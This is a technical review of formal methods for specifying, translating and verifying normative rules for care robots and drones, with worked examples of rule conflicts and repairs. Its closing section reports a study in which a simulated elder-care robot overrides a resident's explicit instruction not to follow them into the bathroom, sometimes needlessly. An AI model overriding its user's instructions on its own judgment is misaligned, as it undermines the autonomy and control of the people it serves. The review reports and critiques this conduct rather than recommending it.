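A planner can find acceptable actions that the rule writers didn't think of. If the curtain rule were instead a constraint that nobody outside may see the user undressed, a planner able to predict what is visible from outside could work out that it may open the curtains in a dark bedroom. The rule writers wouldn't need to add a separate exception.

The same freedom can lead to bad plans. The robot might switch off the lights while the user is getting dressed so that it can open the curtains. This satisfies the constraint, but few users would want it. Stakeholders can read every response a SLEEC rule prescribes and object to any they dislike, but a planner's rules state only what is excluded, so stakeholders have to work out for themselves which plans are still allowed.

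A planner's choices are also harder to explain. Waldner and colleagues' system records which rule applied, the facts behind it and the conclusion, so an engineer can see why the planner rejected a plan. The record doesn't fully explain why the robot chose one of the remaining plans, because that choice depends partly on which plans the random search happened to generate. Choices are even harder to predict when a planner adds up weighted penalties. Lercher and colleagues note that changing a single weight can then alter the planner's behaviour in ways that are difficult to foresee or audit. If the rules are ranked instead, people can at least see which one the robot will break first.

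Some obligations require a care robot to do something, such as explain a refusal or alert a nurse, and do not limit its movement. People may want to know in advance exactly when the robot will do these things. It could therefore plan its movements under constraints and use fixed responses for explanations and calls for help.

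## What a translation of rules must preserve

A layer, an enforcer's program and a constraint on a planner are all translations of a rule first written in words. Casadei and colleagues intend CO-SLEEC to preserve the rules' semantics while the robot works. A translation can fail to preserve them in several ways, and the failure is often hard to notice because the robot still behaves correctly in most situations.

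### Properties of a faithful translation

A translation must impose exactly the obligations that the original imposes in every context. One obligation is missing from the rules for York's dressing robot. If the user falls, the robot must call support within a minute, "unless" the user does not assent, "unless" there is an emergency. Yaman and colleagues say this means that the robot needs the user's assent except in an emergency. But the last exception has no substitute action, so under their semantics the rule requires nothing in an emergency, and a robot that left an injured user on the floor would comply. The exception would have to end with "then call support" to keep the duty.

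A translation can also add obligations that the original rules don't contain, for instance when a programmer confuses the absence of a duty with a prohibition. In SLEECinFRET, Mirani and colleagues give "do not open the window" its own name, because a robot with no duty to open a window may still open it. But a logic solver then treats "open" and "do not open" as unrelated statements that can both be true, so someone has to add that the robot can't do both.

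When a rule's trigger occurs, exactly one of its clauses must be active. *Towards Efficient Norm-Aware Robots’ Decision Making Using Datalog* includes a short example program that breaks this property in a home with two residents. The program records a request to open the window but not who made it. If Ann is dressed, Ben is undressed and both are calm, a single request produces both a duty to open the window because of Ann and a duty to keep it shut because of Ben. The longer program used in the paper's experiments solves this problem for a single request by recording who made it.

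A translation must also keep the exceptions in order. If software stored the curtain rule's exceptions alphabetically, "highly distressed" would come before "undressed". On the nested reading, the rule would then give the wrong answer in both cases that the stakeholders argued about. The robot would open the curtains when the user is undressed and calm, because the first exception fails, and refuse when the user is undressed and highly distressed, because both conditions hold.

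A translation can easily change a rule's timing when two tools use different units of time. York's software converts every duration into seconds, so "within 4 minutes" becomes 240 time units. If the engineers' model of the robot uses one time unit per minute, the robot could wait four hours and still meet the translated deadline.

A rule should not restrict conduct it does not address. The curtain rule, for example, must not stop the robot from phoning for an ambulance while it deals with a request. York's semantics does not always meet this requirement, because a rule also blocks actions mentioned only in its inactive clauses. Yaman and colleagues describe two drone rules that apply when the battery is critical. With a person nearby and a temperature of 33 °C, one rule requires the drone to go home and the other requires it to sound the alarm. The English rules allow the drone to do both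 by flying home with its alarm on. The formal versions do not, because each rule blocks the action the other requires.

Finally, people need to be able to trace each formula or piece of code back to the clause it came from. SLEECinFRET marks the requirements it generates as read-only children of the original rule and recomputes them when someone edits that rule. If the generated requirements were editable, an engineer could correct a formula directly, and the stakeholders would go on reviewing a rule that the robot no longer follows. SLEECinFRET traces rules only as far as the formula. Calinescu and colleagues list the rest of the path, from normative concepts down to low-level robot actions, as an open engineering problem.

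### Why exactly one clause is active

On the nested reading, a rule has exactly one active clause whenever its trigger occurs, and the proof is short. Let C₀ be the trigger and C₁ to Cₙ the conditions of the exceptions. The clauses then have these guards:

- Gᵢ, for i less than n: all of C₀ to Cᵢ hold, and Cᵢ₊₁ does not
- Gₙ: all of C₀ to Cₙ hold

Assume that C₀ holds, and let Cₖ be the last condition in the unbroken run of true conditions that starts at C₀ in the list.

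1. Gₖ holds. Every condition up to Cₖ is true, and either the list ends there or the next condition is false, since otherwise the run would have been longer.
2. No earlier guard holds. If i is less than k, Gᵢ requires Cᵢ₊₁ to be false, but Cᵢ₊₁ belongs to the run and is true.
3. No later guard holds. If i is greater than k, Gᵢ requires Cₖ₊₁ to be true, but the run stopped because Cₖ₊₁ is false.

So exactly one guard holds whenever the trigger occurs. If C₀ is false, no guard holds and the rule requires nothing. When an undressed, calm user asks the robot to open the curtains, C₀ and C₁ are true and C₂ is false, so k is 1 and the robot refuses.

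The same argument shows that the formula adds no obligations. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* checks this for two contexts of the curtain rule by finding truth values that satisfy the formula but make the unwanted obligation false. For example, if the user asks, is dressed and is highly distressed, the formula is satisfied when "open" is true and "keep shut" and "explain" are false, so neither duty follows. This works in any context, provided that the obligations are simple statements separate from the conditions, because the formula is satisfied when the active clause's obligations are true and all others are false. The other clauses have false guards, so their "if" sentences are true whether or not their obligations are.

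The proof assumes that every condition is either true or false and that all the guards use the same readings. A program that checks the camera again for each guard can break the second assumption. Suppose the user is undressed when the program tests the default's guard, so that guard fails. The user then puts on a dressing gown. Both remaining guards require an undressed user, so they fail too, and the robot doesn't respond to the request. SLEEC@run.time and York's process avoid this because each evaluates a rule with a single set of readings.

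### The cost of reasoning

Writing the guards out in full makes a rule longer. Counting the trigger, the curtain rule has three conditions, and they appear eight times in its guards. A rule with ten exceptions has 11 conditions, which appear 76 times, and a rule with twenty exceptions has 21, which appear 251 times. Troquard and colleagues state that, in general, the compiled formula grows with the square of the rule's length. This growth is harmless for realistic rules, and an ordinary program can avoid it with nested if-statements, which test each condition at most once.

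Drawing conclusions from a whole set of rules can be much harder. A set of rules *entails* an obligation if the obligation is true in every assignment that makes all the rules true. The obvious method is to try every assignment, but 40 statements already have about a trillion possible assignments. Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding entailment is *coNP-complete*, even if every condition and obligation is a single statement or its negation.

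Deciding whether the rules entail an obligation is in the class coNP, which means that a "no" answer always has a short proof. The proof is a single assignment that makes all the rules true and the obligation false. Checking it is quick because the compiled rules are only quadratically longer than the originals.

The problem is also at least as hard as any other in that class. Troquard and colleagues show this by writing a famously hard problem as SLEEC rules. In *3SAT*, the question is whether some assignment satisfies a long list of conditions of the form "x or y or z", where each letter stands for a statement or its negation. Each condition on the list becomes one rule:

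if not x, then z, unless y

Because the exception requires nothing, the rule says that z is true if x and y are both false, which is the same as "x or y or z". The rules can entail an obligation that none of them mentions only if no assignment satisfies them all, because any assignment that did would still satisfy them with that obligation set to false. A fast method for checking entailment would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly, and every known algorithm for 3SAT can take exponential time in the worst case.

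A robot rarely faces this difficulty during a task. In the 3SAT construction, the same statement can be a condition in one rule and an obligation in another. But a robot's conditions normally come from its sensors, and its obligations are actions. If it knows whether each condition holds and every obligation is a plain list of actions, it can find the active clause of each rule and list the actions it requires. The hard cases arise when facts are missing, or when analysts ask what the rules imply across all possible contexts.

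Troquard and colleagues also identify a special case that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the rules. In this case, every condition is negative, such as "not dressed", and every obligation is positive, such as "open". The sentence for clause i then becomes a list of alternatives joined by "or", at most one of which is negative. To test whether the rules entail an obligation, a program adds the statement that the obligation is false and checks whether all the sentences can still be true together. Swapping true and false throughout turns the sentences into *Horn clauses*, which have at most one positive alternative. Horn clauses are easy to check because the program can start with what must be true and keep adding whatever follows, without guessing.

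The curtain rule fits this special case after some renaming. Its conditions become "not silent", "not dressed" and "not calm", and a single name can stand for both refusing and explaining. But the same robot's draft rule about calling for help by video needs "dressed" as a positive condition, so the two rules together do not fit. Troquard and colleagues themselves call such restrictions drastic.

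### Faster reasoning with Datalog

The Datalog encoding by Mirani and colleagues uses the separation between conditions and obligations. Datalog is a language for deriving new facts from a database of known ones. The program has one table for each kind of observation, such as who is dressed, and one for each kind of obligation. Each clause of a SLEEC rule becomes one or more Datalog rules, which fill in the obligation tables. The program never searches through assignments, because it treats any observation missing from the database as false (negation as failure).

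Mirani and colleagues contrast this with more general methods. Answer-set programs can be harder still than the coNP problem above, and both Prolog and the logic in the tool by Feng and colleagues are *undecidable* in general, which means that no algorithm can settle every question in them. Datalog gains its speed by leaving things out:

- Obligations take effect immediately, so "within four minutes" and "otherwise" are unavailable.
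- The program assumes that the rules are consistent. If two rules require opposite actions, it lists both.
- It answers questions about one set of observations at a time, not about all the contexts the robot might meet.

In a later paper, Mirani suggests adding timing through special predicates and notes that the encoding cannot express an ordered sequence of actions, such as visiting a series of rooms on patrol.

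The first experiment extended the curtain rule to many users and rooms and added another exception, which forbids opening curtains in a room where the user is not present. On a laptop, the program worked out the obligations for a million users and ten million rooms in about 12 seconds. The running time grew in proportion to the number of rooms, while the number of rules stayed the same.

The second experiment tested longer rules. A software agent gives money to whichever charity has received the fewest donations, and uses its owner's order of preference to break ties. The rule starts with the least preferred charity and adds one exception for each of the others: "donate to charity 1, unless charity 2 has the fewest donations, in which case donate to charity 2", and so on. Increasing the number of past donors from 100 to a million barely changed the running time, but adding charities slowed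 the program, which took almost 15 minutes with 1,000 charities. Written out in full, a rule that long contains about 500,000 conditions, counting repeats, which probably explains much of the delay.

The charity rule also shows why a translation has to state which reading of "unless" it uses. The encoding uses the last-match reading, which the rule requires. If only charity 3 has the fewest donations, the nested reading stops at charity 2 because its condition fails, and the money goes to charity 1 instead of charity 3.

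Both experiments are far larger than a robot in one home would need. They leave little doubt that Datalog can find a care robot's current obligations quickly, although Mirani and colleagues measured the method on a laptop rather than on the kind of on-board computer with limited resources that it was meant for. Neither experiment tested whether a robot then carries out the obligations on time.

### Checking a whole robot design

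A robot's design can make it break even a correctly translated rule, so Yaman and colleagues check designs written in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a RoboChart model as a set of modules, each with a robotic platform and one or more controllers that run in parallel. The controllers are finite state machines, with states such as "idle" and "dressing".

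RoboChart's software translates the diagrams into tock-CSP, so a program can compare the design and the rule as two processes. A *trace* of a process is a list of events in an order that the process allows. The design conforms to a rule if the rule allows every trace of the design, with the same order and timing, when events that don't appear in the rule are ignored. FDR, a *model checker*, searches all the design's possible behaviour for a trace that fails this test and, if it finds one, prints it as a counterexample.

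A translation should ignore events outside the rule because the robot also has other tasks to perform. A drone does not break a rule by navigating, spraying water or reporting a fire between two of the rule's events.

Measures need different treatment. In tock-CSP, reading the temperature is an event like any other, so a standard comparison would require the robot to take its readings exactly as the rule's process does. It would reject a design that checked the temperature before looking for people if the rule's process used the opposite order, and it would require a temperature-reading mechanism even in a robot that already has the information from elsewhere. Calinescu and colleagues explain that the rules are not meant to constrain how a robot keeps track of its surroundings. York's definition therefore lets the design read measures in any order and take extra readings, but the values in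 the two traces must agree at each event that the rule mentions. Otherwise, a design could pass by treating the user as dressed while the rule's process treated the same user as undressed.

The home-care robot that put its errand before an emergency call failed this check. Calinescu and colleagues print the full trace, in which each tock is a minute:

| Time after the fall | Events in the trace |
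|---|---|
| Before the fall | Mealtime arrives, the user is not busy, and the robot informs them. One minute later, it starts fetching ingredients. |
| 0 minutes | The robot detects the user on the floor |
| 3 minutes | The robot abandons the errand |
| 5 minutes | The robot finds that the user agrees to a call, and calls emergency support |

The call comes after five tocks and the rule allows four, so the design does not conform. Checking late for the user's agreement is not in itself a violation, because the rule doesn't constrain when the robot reads a measure.

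With tocks this long, the checker could accept a call that is almost a minute late. Shorter tocks would reduce the error but give the checker many more steps to explore.

### A drone and a dressing robot

Yaman and colleagues tried the method on designs for their firefighting drone and dressing robot. Five experts from fields including law, ethics, psychology and engineering wrote most of the rules. The researchers added four sample rules for the drone and seven synthetic ones for the dressing robot.

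| | Drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the start | 17 | 21 |
| Rules left after removing conflicts and redundancies | 9 | 16 |
| Remaining rules checked against the design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules the design broke | 1 | 1 |

Most of the remaining rules went unchecked because they mentioned abilities that the designs lacked. This was partly deliberate, since the researchers had encouraged the experts to imagine future versions of the robots to test the language. But a claim that a robot "conforms to its rules" can mislead if nobody says how many of the rules were relevant to its design.

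#### The drone

The drone is designed to start its camera when the temperature is above 35 °C and the wind is not strong. While recording, it checks for people once a second and sounds the alarm if it finds someone. If the battery becomes critically low, it flies home.

In a preliminary check with the sample rules, this design obeyed the two-second limit for the alarm but broke the rule that the drone must not go home for five minutes after sounding it. In the counterexample, the drone finds a person, sounds the alarm and flies home one second later because its battery is low. For the main study, the rule was changed to apply only if the battery was charged when the alarm sounded, and the design passed. The changed rule doesn't cover the counterexample, so a drone with a low battery may still approach its operators with the alarm on.

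In the main study, the design broke the rule that a drone with a critical battery must go home, unless a person is nearby and the temperature exceeds a set maximum, in which case the drone must sound the alarm. The design sends the drone home without checking again for people. Here the fault is in the design, and Yaman and colleagues say the engineers would have to change it.

#### The dressing robot

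The dressing robot has one state machine for dressing the user and another that runs alongside it to handle falls and curtain requests. The checker confirmed that the design obeyed the rules about opening the curtains, calling support after a fall, and how long dressing may take.

The result for the curtains is weaker than it sounds, because York's version of the rule requires only that the robot refuse an undressed user's request within 30 seconds. Refusing ends the obligation until the next request, so a robot that refused and then opened the curtains a second later would conform. The original rule requires two actions, keeping the curtains shut and explaining why, but the experts had noticed that the language could not combine two actions in one response.

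The written description of the design also doesn't match this result. In it, the robot opens the curtains if the user is neither underdressed nor highly distressed, and otherwise refuses. A robot built that way would refuse a highly distressed user, which the rule forbids. Since the checker accepted the design, the description is presumably wrong.

The design failed on a rule about abandoned dressing. If the user gives up on getting dressed, the robot has two minutes to agree with them on another try. If they don't agree in that time, the robot must call support, provided the user assents. The engineer had separately required every support call to go through within a minute. In the counterexample, the user falls and agrees to a call, the robot starts calling, and then the user gives up on getting dressed. The call must go through within a minute, but the dressing rule blocks it for two minutes.

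The ban on calling support during those two minutes comes from how York treats actions in clauses that are not yet active, not from the wording of the dressing rule. The same treatment stopped the drone from flying home with its alarm on, and here it makes a prompt call for a fallen user count as a violation. The domain expert the researchers consulted agreed that one minute was too strict, so their remedy was to relax the deadline. But the published rule about falls also requires the call within a minute, so a slower call could break that rule instead. It would be safer to rewrite the dressing rule so that it doesn't block calls made for other reasons.

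Checking took 14 seconds for the drone and 863 seconds for the dressing robot, on a server with two terabytes of memory. That is fast enough for checks done before a robot goes into service. Larger designs could take far longer, because the number of situations to explore can grow explosively. Yaman and colleagues also note that FDR is not optimised for models with time, and they suggest theorem proving as an alternative because it does not have to visit every situation.

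### What the proofs leave out

A proof of conformance applies to a model of the robot. The checker covers the cases where userUnderDressed is true and where it is false, but it does not test whether the value is correct. If a bath towel in the camera image is misclassified as a dress, the robot can open the curtains in front of an undressed user while still following the verified design.

Learned components are mostly absent from these models too. The design represents the dressing robot's most difficult task, getting a person's arms into a coat, as an operation called Dress that takes some time and then signals that it has finished. The proof covers only when this operation starts and stops, whatever controls the robot's arm. Yaman and colleagues add that developers cannot fully verify a system before use if it keeps learning afterwards, and they list checks during operation as future research.

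*Towards Continuous Assurance* follows a common strategy for limiting this problem by putting the safety decisions in a small part of the software that engineers can model completely. In its example, a ground vehicle inspects nuclear sites for radiation, and a controller called a safety wrapper sets the vehicle's speed. One of the formal checks is that the right speed command follows each radiation reading. Keeping these decisions in one place also makes it easier to trace a requirement to the part of the model that implements it. But the check would still succeed if the radiation detector were stuck at zero, because the wrapper would send the right speed command for a reading of zero.

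The models also contain assumptions about hardware and outside services. The dressing robot's one-minute deadline for support calls covers dialling and getting a connection. In the model, the call always meets this deadline because the engineers wrote it in as a requirement. A real telephone network can be busy, and the proof does not cover what the robot does in that case.

Software can close part of the gap between the model and the robot. According to Calinescu and colleagues, existing tools can generate code from a verified RoboChart model, so programmers don't have to translate it by hand. Tests can examine the finished software, including parts that the model omits. SLEECinFRET derives such tests from the rules. In its nursing-home window example, which has one rule about requests and another about freezing weather, it produced 13 test cases. Each is a sequence of inputs that shows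 how to satisfy or violate a requirement. Unlike a proof, tests cover only the cases that someone runs, and they can miss the same problems that a proof misses. The 750 cases for the rehabilitation robot, for example, used simulated perception. Calinescu and colleagues also suggest checking the robot with detailed simulations of it and its surroundings, but say that researchers have yet to work out how to link such simulations formally to the rules.

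## Conflicting, missing and over-restrictive rules

A conformance check takes the rules as given. If the rules contradict each other, no design can satisfy them all, and if they allow something harmful, a harmful design can pass. Tools can find some of these faults before anyone designs the robot.

### Four kinds of fault

Feng and colleagues look for four faults:

- A *conflict* leaves the robot no way to obey all its rules. A *vacuous conflict* arises every time a rule's trigger occurs, and a *situational conflict* arises only in certain circumstances.
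- A rule is *redundant* if the other rules already require everything it requires.
- A rule set is *insufficient* if a robot can obey every rule and still do something that people want to prevent, which Feng and colleagues call a *concern*.
- A rule set is *over-restrictive* if the robot cannot achieve one of its purposes without breaking a rule.

Most of their examples involve the dressing robot. Slightly shortened, three of them are:

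| Fault | Rules | Why it is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. Do not open them within 40 minutes of a request. | Every request makes the robot break a rule |
| Redundancy | On a request, signal at once. Open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. Open them within 30 minutes of a request. | The last rule adds nothing to the other two |
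| Over-restrictiveness | Call support within 10 minutes of a fall. Leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. | The robot must leave within 25 minutes, but its purpose is to stay for 30 |

Small changes can remove a fault or turn it into a different one. If the robot had 40 minutes to open the curtains after the signal, the 30-minute rule would no longer be redundant. If the team made the 30-minute stay a rule instead of a purpose, the over-restrictive set would contain a vacuous conflict, because the robot would break a rule after every fall.

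A tool can recognise a conflict or a redundancy from the rules themselves, but people have to supply the purposes and concerns, and they can get these wrong too. For example, the formula that Feng and colleagues give for a privacy concern describes a request from a user who is *not* underdressed, and the same formula appears later in their paper as an example of desirable behaviour.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* recommends repairing conflicts first, then insufficiency and over-restrictiveness, and redundancies last. The order matters because, while the two curtain rules in the first row conflict, no sequence of events that includes a request can satisfy all the rules. Any concern that begins with a request therefore looks impossible, and any other rule triggered by a request looks redundant. Stakeholders may choose to keep some redundancies.

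### Actions that exclude each other

One rule might require a robot to open a door when an alarm sounds, while another requires it to close the same door. A person can see the conflict, but a checking program treats OpenDoor and CloseDoor as unrelated names. Unless someone specifies that the two actions exclude each other, the program allows both to happen at the same instant.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization* gives a less obvious example, in which a robot with a low battery must both mute its notifications and send the user a warning. The paper extends York's language so that people can state that two events contradict each other, that one always involves the other, or that one must come first. Measures can also be related; for example, an open door cannot be locked.

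"Contradictory" means only that two events never happen at the same moment. If the robot has five minutes to open the door and five minutes to close it, it can do one after the other and obey both rules. To express what people probably meant, the rules would have to specify whether the door should be open or closed afterwards.

Rules without deadlines cause another difficulty. The logic Feng and colleagues use treats a response with no time limit as due immediately, so the two low-battery rules conflict once the relation is in place. In York's semantics, the robot can respond at any time, so it can mute its notifications now and warn the user later.

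Writing down every relation by hand is tedious, so the researchers asked GPT-4 to suggest relations for nine systems, and a program filtered out logically inconsistent suggestions. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist then reviewed the remaining 103 and accepted 53 by majority, 27 of which were pairs of contradictory events. With the accepted relations, the checker found 13 faults it had missed before: six vacuous conflicts and seven redundancies. Nine of the 13 were in the rules for DAISY, a system that assesses patients arriving at an emergency department.

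Half of the model's suggestions were wrong, so human review was necessary. But the review could not reveal relations that the model had failed to suggest. The model suggested none for the dressing robot, although that robot's rules mention 54 events.

### A fall and a smoke alarm

The home-care robot that Calinescu and colleagues use as their example comes from a project called ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction). Two of its rules concern emergency calls:

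- When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot calls emergency support within two minutes.
- When someone is on the floor, the robot calls emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for four minutes.

Each rule looks reasonable by itself. Now suppose the user falls and does not assent to a call, and then the smoke alarm goes off. Count time in minutes from the fall, and let *s* be the time of the alarm. The fall rule forbids a call from 0 to 4. The smoke rule requires a call at some time *t* between *s* and *s* + 2. To obey both, the robot needs a time that satisfies

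4 < t ≤ s + 2

Such a time exists only if *s* is greater than 2. If the alarm sounds less than two minutes after the fall, the deadline for the call passes before the ban ends, and the robot must break one of the rules. (The paper's discussion gives the ban as three minutes, but the printed rule has four.)

Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. The condition then becomes 1 < t ≤ s + 2. When the alarm follows the fall, *s* is at least 0, so the deadline is at least 2 minutes and the robot always has at least one minute in which it may call.

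| Alarm sounds | Call due by | With a four-minute ban | With a one-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 minutes after the fall | 2.5 minutes | No compliant call | Call after 1 minute |
| 1.5 minutes after the fall | 3.5 minutes | No compliant call | Call at once |
| 3 minutes after the fall | 5 minutes | Call after 4 minutes | Call at once |

A conflict check does not detect the problem in the last row. With the four-minute ban, the robot can obey both rules, but only by waiting a minute before it reports a possible fire.

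The shorter ban removes the clash when the alarm follows the fall, but a similar one remains when the alarm comes first. If the alarm sounds, the robot puts off the call, and the user falls 90 seconds later and does not assent, the robot has 30 seconds left to make the call, but the shorter ban lasts a minute. This is still a situational conflict by Feng and colleagues' definition, because the robot had broken no rule when the user fell. The robot can avoid the conflict by calling as soon as it hears the alarm.

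The repair also means that, after an ordinary fall with no smoke, a conscious user who refuses a call is protected from an unwanted one for only a minute. An exception for smoke would be more precise, but York's process reads the measures only once, so the exception would not apply if the alarm sounded a minute after the fall.

Another solution is to give the smoke rule priority while the robot is running. Calinescu and colleagues describe a guardrail that blocks the call after a refusal unless a higher-priority trigger, such as a smoke alarm, applies. This works whichever event comes first. But the printed rules do not include the priority, so stakeholders who review only those rules will not see it.

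According to the Normative Requirements Repository's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)*, stakeholders on the original ALMI team tried a different repair, adding an event called AskCallHelp to resolve a situational conflict. Judging by its name, the event lets the robot ask about calling for help.

### A user who cannot answer

A worse fault is that, even without smoke, a robot could obey the fall rule and leave an unconscious user on the floor indefinitely. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the exception applies and the robot must not call during the first four minutes. After that it may call, but no rule requires it to.

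The two ALMI rules need not conflict for this to happen, so a search for conflicts would not reveal it. It shows up as over-restrictiveness if the stakeholders have listed prompt help for an unresponsive person as one of the robot's purposes. The repair adds a measure, userResponsive, to the exception. With the shorter ban included, the revised rule works like this:

| User assents | User is responsive | What the robot must do after a fall |
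|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Call within four minutes |
| No | Yes | Not call for one minute |
| No | No | Call within four minutes |

The robot needs another capability to check the new condition. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that it could ask "Are you okay?" and use a learned perception system to check for a response. A user who didn't hear the question would then count as unresponsive and might get an unwanted call. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a robot that takes a voice from the television for a response could treat an unconscious user as someone who has refused.

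Asking the question also takes time, and York's process would read userResponsive before the user could answer. The developers could have the robot ask first and register the fall afterwards, but then the four minutes would start late.

### Checking pairs and checking the whole set

York's tools use the model checker FDR to compare rules two at a time. Two rules conflict if no robot could always obey both. One is redundant if any robot that obeys the other also obeys it. Comparing pairs is enough to find the conflict between the fall and smoke rules.

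Some faults appear only when three or more rules are considered together. In the redundancy example, the duty to signal and the duty to open the curtains after a signal make the 30-minute rule redundant only in combination, so comparing pairs of rules does not reveal it. If a rule required the robot to stay with a fallen user for 30 minutes, a pairwise check would show that it can clash with the rule about leaving after a call. The check would not show that the clash happens after every fall, because that depends on the separate rule that requires the call.

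Feng and colleagues' tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, checks the set as a whole. It translates the rules into first-order logic, and a solver called LEGOS searches for a sequence of events that satisfies a given combination of statements:

| Fault | What LEGOS searches for | The fault exists if |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | All rules obeyed, and this rule's trigger occurs | It finds nothing |
| Redundancy | All other rules obeyed, and this one broken | It finds nothing |
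| Over-restrictiveness | All rules obeyed, and the purpose achieved | It finds nothing |
| Insufficiency | All rules obeyed, and the concern occurs | It finds an example |

When there is no such sequence, LEGOS produces a proof, and the tool uses the proof to highlight the clauses responsible.

Situational conflicts are harder to find, because the tool must identify a situation from which every possible future breaks a rule. LEGOS-SLEEC therefore uses a simpler check, looking for a rule whose required response is blocked at the moment the rule is triggered. In the ALMI example, the smoke rule requires a call within a period that the ban covers completely. Feng and colleagues argue that every situational conflict found this way is real. But the method misses conflicts in which no response is directly blocked, so finding no conflicts does not prove that there are none.

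The two tools can also give different results for the same pair of rules. The logic used by LEGOS restricts only the actions in the clause that applies, so it lets the firefighting drone fly home with its alarm on, which York's semantics forbids. Calinescu and colleagues call the two methods complementary, but a team that uses both can expect some differences caused by the semantics rather than the rules.

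### Faults in real rule sets

In 2024, Feng and colleagues published results for 233 rules covering nine systems, including ALMI, the dressing robot, a forest drone and a system that monitors drivers' attention. Eight stakeholders, among them a lawyer, an ethicist and several engineers, had written the rules and reviewed them by hand. LEGOS-SLEEC then checked each set in less than a minute:

| Fault | Number found |
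|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 |
| Redundancy | 8 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 |
| Insufficiency | 38 |

These add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The stakeholders dismissed six further reports of insufficiency as spurious. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives only 40 faults for 233 rules checked with the first version of the tool, and does not explain the difference. The totals are therefore best treated as rough.

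Manual review seems to have removed the vacuous conflicts but left 20 situational ones. Each of those depended on a particular combination of two or three measures out of 20 or more, which a reader could easily overlook. More than half of all the faults were insufficiencies, meaning the rules permitted something the stakeholders wanted to prevent.

The stakeholders were co-authors of the paper, and many of the systems had already been corrected in earlier rounds. Less polished rule sets can have many more faults. In a later experiment in *Normative Requirements Operationalization*, a lawyer and a doctor wrote 57 rules for Casper, a robot for people with dementia, and checked them only by hand. The tool then found 24 conflicts, 22 of them vacuous, and 12 redundancies. The pair next wrote 28 rules for a health-monitoring app with the tool's help and resolved every fault it reported. On average,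 working with the tool took at least twice as long.

### Repairing the rules

In the 2024 study, 60% of the repairs added a rule and 23% refined an existing one. The stakeholders deleted or merged rules much less often. Adding rules is the natural response when the existing ones are insufficient, but a new rule can conflict with the others.

The rules for a factory robot in the Normative Requirements Repository's *CSI Cobot (Confident Safety Integration for Collaborative Robots)* show how this can happen. The stakeholders deleted a duplicate rule and added several new ones, each in response to a concern. Some of the new rules apply when a person nearby acts unpredictably. One requires the robot to ask for permission, another forbids it to move when it asks, and a third requires it to move away from the person if a route is available. The robot cannot move away without moving, but the rules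 use separate names for the two events, so a checker would miss the conflict unless someone specified that moving away is a kind of moving.

*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a tool that passes FDR's output to a language model, which explains the conflict and suggests two fixes. Choosing between them still means deciding which obligation should give way.

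Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) describe such a decision in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*. Their system monitors a patient's vital signs through sensors on the body. If the patient reduces their consent from full to partial monitoring while the system is tracking them outdoors, one rule forbids further tracking and another requires it. LEGOS-SLEEC found the conflict, and the system's engineer met with two software requirements experts to resolve it.

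The engineer objected that stopping the sensors would defeat the system's main purpose. The group agreed to keep them running, anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it. They then removed the rule against outdoor tracking. This resolved the conflict, but the system still collects measurements that the patient no longer agrees to. No patient, lawyer or ethicist took part in the session.

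Silva Junior and colleagues distinguish "hard" ethics, such as non-negotiable safety requirements, from "soft" ethics, such as privacy and autonomy, which allow trade-offs. The distinction may be useful, but it does not clearly make consent negotiable, because their own model classifies the consent goal as legal as well as ethical and social.

### Can a list of exceptions be complete?

A tool can compare a rule set only with itself and with the purposes and concerns that people have listed. Moral *particularists* doubt that any finite set of rules could capture a moral norm. In their view, a fact that is a reason for an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or a reason against it. For example, the fact that a user is undressed is normally a reason to keep the curtains shut, but it is irrelevant in a dark room. If firefighters outside are looking for people to rescue, the robot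 should open the curtains whatever the user is wearing.

A team can add an exception for each of these cases, but the exceptions have their own exceptions. For example, a dark bedroom stops being private when a car's headlights shine in. If particularists are right, the stakeholders could keep adding exceptions forever without completing the list, even if they forgot nothing.

Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark from 1950 that nobody can write rules for what a person should do "in every conceivable set of circumstances". In Turing's example, a driver may have one rule to stop at a red traffic light and another to go at green, but a fault could make both lights appear together, creating a situational conflict. Turing added that one might decide it is safest to stop, but that this could well cause difficulty later.

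*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) points out that what people find obviously reasonable in a given situation is very difficult to write down as requirements. Engineers are used to systems that operate in relatively narrow settings, but an autonomous system also has to deal with bystanders and others who never chose to use it.

#### Letting a robot bend its rules

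One proposal lets the robot break a rule when doing so would help someone. *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023) tests this in a simulation where a robot follows an elderly resident around the house to record their daily activities. The resident tells it not to follow them into the bathroom, where they normally spend about ten minutes, and then does not come out.

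The rule-bending robot compares the situation with cases for which it has stored expert opinions. It also has adjustable priorities, which the researchers set to favour wellbeing over autonomy. It bends a rule only if the expert opinion and these priorities both support it. The researchers compared it with a robot that always follows its rules and with one that adds up the benefits of each action.

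When the resident never came out, the rule-following robot stayed outside. The robot that added up benefits went to check only after a long wait, while the rule-bending robot went after about 15 minutes. The rule-bending robot also adapted sensibly when its battery was low or when the resident had a history of injury in the bathroom. In another run, the resident was fine and just took 20 minutes, but the rule-bending robot still went to check on them, violating their autonomy for no benefit.

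After 15 minutes, these two cases look identical from outside the door. Without more information, a robot can't handle both correctly, whether it follows a rule or judges when to make an exception. A robot that could knock or alert a carer would have a better option, but the simulated robot could only stay outside, go in or go to its charger.

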